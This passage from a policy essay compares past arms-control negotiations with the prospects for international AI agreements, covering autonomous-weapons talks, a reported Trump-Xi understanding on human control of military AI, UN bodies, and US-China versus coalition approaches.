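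Wan and colleagues want a similar process for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. Their case became stronger in November 2026, when the CCW's members met in Geneva for a week. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Any one of the 128 members could block the proposal, and activists accused Russia and the United States of resisting stronger language.

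An agreement among smaller countries can still do some good if many of them own the weapons it bans. Countries that destroyed their cluster munitions made the world a little safer, even though Russia kept its own. A country that has never trained a frontier AI model can't reduce the danger in this way by promising not to train one.

### Where the cases disagree

A shock does not always lead to an agreement. The Cuban missile crisis probably helped the partial test ban, which followed nine months later, but the Baruch Plan failed even though Hiroshima was a far greater shock. In autumn 2001, anthrax letters killed five people in the United States, yet that December the US government tried to disband the group that had been negotiating the biological protocol.

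A crisis may be more likely to lead to an agreement when governments already have a draft, as they did in 1963. But that can't be the whole explanation, since negotiators working on biological weapons had a nearly finished text when the anthrax letters arrived and still didn't reach an agreement.

Agreement among scientists does not guarantee that negotiations will succeed. In 1958, experts quickly agreed on how to detect nuclear tests, but new data soon undermined their conclusions. Government experts also spent two years identifying ways to check for biological weapons before the protocol talks began, but they couldn't settle what the United States was willing to let inspectors see.

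Consensus rules give every government a veto, but a government uses it only if it dislikes the text enough to take the blame. These rules held up the comprehensive test ban and the talks on autonomous weapons. But the Geneva conference where India blocked the test ban had agreed on the Chemical Weapons Convention four years earlier, also by consensus, so the rules alone do not explain the failures.

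Domestic ratification is easier to interpret. The Senate approved the partial test ban in 1963 after Kennedy promised the generals more underground tests, and it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention after industry explained what rejecting it would cost. In 1999 it rejected the comprehensive test ban, which offered the armed forces little and had no large industry behind it. Three cases are weak evidence, and Republicans and Democrats were also more hostile to each other in 1999 than in 1963. Still, a president who wants an AI treaty would be wise to find supporters in business and the armed forces before signing it.

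### Washington, Beijing and the lead

At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that he still opposed "anything to control and stifle" it. He then met Xi to discuss the dangers of AI and other topics.

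These positions are compatible if Trump objects to international bodies but not to bargains he makes himself. Bessent has said that as AI advances, the two countries will need to take up "new areas of risk management", according to The Straits Times. Another Trump-Xi meeting is expected at the G20 in Miami this month.

The harder problem is the American lead, which Trump put at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" in September. CBS News reported that he suspected others wanted to slow the United States because it was ahead, and that he said he was "not looking to open it up". If he believes this, he would see a cap as giving up an advantage. To Xi, a cap that froze both countries at their present level would look much like the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues therefore doubt that a broad agreement is likely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean.

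A smaller American lead might make a deal easier, but it would also make the race more dangerous until a deal was reached. Stafford and colleagues find, in a model that Hatz describes, that races between closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, so governments can't count on a safe period of equality in which to negotiate.

China says it wants the United Nations to play the central role. In Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, a foreign ministry spokesman presented the talks with Washington as part of the same effort. China has also promoted its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. At the 2025 APEC summit, which Trump did not attend, Xi said the organization could make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025).

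Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and 38 have now signed, including Russia (Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*). The organisation's tasks include sharing technology, coordinating national strategies and running joint research. None of these would limit what Chinese developers may train, so Beijing gives up little by supporting it. China also has many supporters at the United Nations, and it can use its Security Council veto to block any resolution that would force it to accept a limit.

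On 15 November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The declaration concerns the security of sensitive technology, infrastructure and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. So the United States does favour international cooperation on AI when it protects the American lead.

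### Developers who want to slow down

Some AI developers are now calling for measures that Trump refuses. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has published an essay that calls for slower development of advanced AI and proposes new laws. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that researchers would have to depart from the "default path" to prevent one (VOA). Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted his essay and called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

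The developers' support matters, given how much the chemical companies helped in 1997. But the chemical companies supported a particular text after practising the inspections it required. A developer that calls for everyone to slow down has not yet shown that it would admit foreign inspectors, or accept a limit that hurt it more than its rivals. Trial inspections at a few American data centres would be a good way to find out, and would also show what developers would need to conceal under managed access.

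European ministers responded to the warnings on 1 December. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, said the EU should speak with one voice and initiate a global agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. His government had earlier proposed putting outside evaluators in the laboratories that develop the most advanced models. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, stressed that Europe needs to catch up with those laboratories. A government can want both a global agreement and to catch up, but wanting to catch up makes it harder to persuade Washington that the agreement is only about safety.

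### What Trump and Xi agreed about military AI

The most specific result of the Shenzhen meeting is an understanding that, as far as the public knows, is recorded only in Bessent's remarks. In his CNBC interview on 20 November, he said the two presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. The Straits Times reported that he later described the understanding more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

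Only the narrow version would permit an officer to launch an attack in which a swarm of drones then chooses its own targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The governments would have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough, since an officer who approves a computer's recommendation in two seconds is involved but contributes little.

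The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account of the meeting. It reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This account is compatible with Bessent's version but does not confirm it.

Joe Biden and Xi's 2024 promise to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons was firmer because both governments recorded it in their written accounts, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. It covered a single decision, which no leader was eager to hand to a machine. The 2026 understanding is broader, and armies have more to lose from it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Without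 clear limits, he expects commanders under pressure to rely on the AI's recommendations.

The day after Bessent's interview, the talks in Geneva ended without binding rules on autonomous weapons. A government may prefer an unwritten understanding with one rival to a treaty with 128 members because it can interpret the understanding as it likes, though this also limits what the rival can expect from it. The United States and China could improve on an unwritten understanding with little effort by publishing the same sentence in English and Chinese.

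### The UN panel, the dialogue and the summits

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI, including the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has 40 members from every region and first met on 3 March 2026. In its preliminary report on 1 July, it warned that AI was advancing faster than scientists could understand it or governments could regulate it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's chairs, said science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*. The panel's first full assessment is due in 2027.

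Guterres asked the UN's AI panel to help governments move "from competing claims to shared facts" (Guterres, in *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). Tony Oweke's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) explains that this is difficult because governments need advice that takes politics into account, but scientists lose credibility if governments influence their findings. Oweke had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

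The panel covers subjects from schools to security, while the 1958 experts only had to say whether instruments could detect an explosion. A narrower question, such as how reliably inspectors could measure a training run, would be more useful to treaty negotiators.

The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brings governments together to discuss the subject. It held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, which left governments only five days to read the panel's report. The chairs wrote afterwards that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must seek "common understandings" on priorities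 before a UN review that September, but none of this commits any government to negotiate a treaty.

Governments disagree partly about the purpose of AI safety. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped negotiate the UN's 2024 digital compact, told Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that some developing countries, wary of another Non-Proliferation Treaty, had asked whether "safety" was a way to deny them access to the technology. She thinks governments have since moved closer together on the need to manage AI's risks. Richer countries could encourage this by offering access to tested models, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered reactors, but preferably with firmer promises.

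Outside the United Nations, governments have met at a series of AI summits. The first, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, focused on safety, and both the United States and China signed its declaration. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments. The Paris summit in February 2025 put more emphasis on investment and public benefit, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its statement. India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. More countries now take part, but the summits have moved away from their original focus on safety.

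### Two powers first, or a coalition?

The best argument for starting with the United States and China is that nearly all frontier developers are there. A deal between them would cover most of the danger at once, and neither could complain that the other had stayed out. The partial test ban began with three governments, and more than a hundred others joined later. The superpowers also settled the core of the Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves. Two governments can keep secrets, trade concessions and change the text quickly, whereas the UN dialogue has not yet chosen its themes.

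A bilateral deal also lets each side choose a subject it can manage. Trump and Xi already have an incident channel and an understanding on military AI, and they could next agree to notify each other of very large training runs. An executive agreement would not need the votes of 67 senators, though a later president could abandon it more easily than a treaty.

This route is weak because it depends on two people. Trump doesn't want to slow down, and a quarrel over Taiwan or chips could end the talks. Other countries would also have no say in rules that affect them. They might resist a deal that kept AI in American and Chinese hands, as India resisted the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

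One argument for a coalition is that its members need not wait for other countries to join. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in Shenzhen that it was "past time" for international frameworks and called their absence an "enormous risk", Daily Sabah reports. A group including Canada, the EU, Japan and South Korea could write rules on testing and incident reporting, set a deadline and vote, as governments did on cluster munitions. American companies want to sell to those countries, so the rules would affect them even if the United States never joined. The 1944 Chicago conference on civil aviation is also an encouraging precedent. The Soviet Union stayed away but joined the International Civil Aviation Organization 26 years later.

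Such a coalition could also control supplies that other countries need. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and Japan and South Korea supply other essential parts. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz describes, would have members regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and restrict supplies of chips and other inputs to countries that stay out. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a club of advanced countries could deepen global inequality, so members would have to follow through on sharing the benefits.

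The coalition seems very unlikely to use this power against the United States, though. Japan, South Korea and Britain have just signed the San Francisco Declaration with Washington, and most of the likely members rely on American troops or weapons. ASML also needs American parts. The coalition could put more pressure on China, but China would then see it as another tool of American policy, and China already has 38 signatories for its own organisation.

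Whether negotiations have to start with the United States and China depends on what the agreement covers. For a limit on AI training they do, however poor the prospects, because a coalition without the two leading countries would leave out nearly everyone it needed to restrain. Incident reporting and testing rules don't have to wait for them. A coalition could have those working within a year or two, and would then have a tested text to offer if an accident changed minds in either government.
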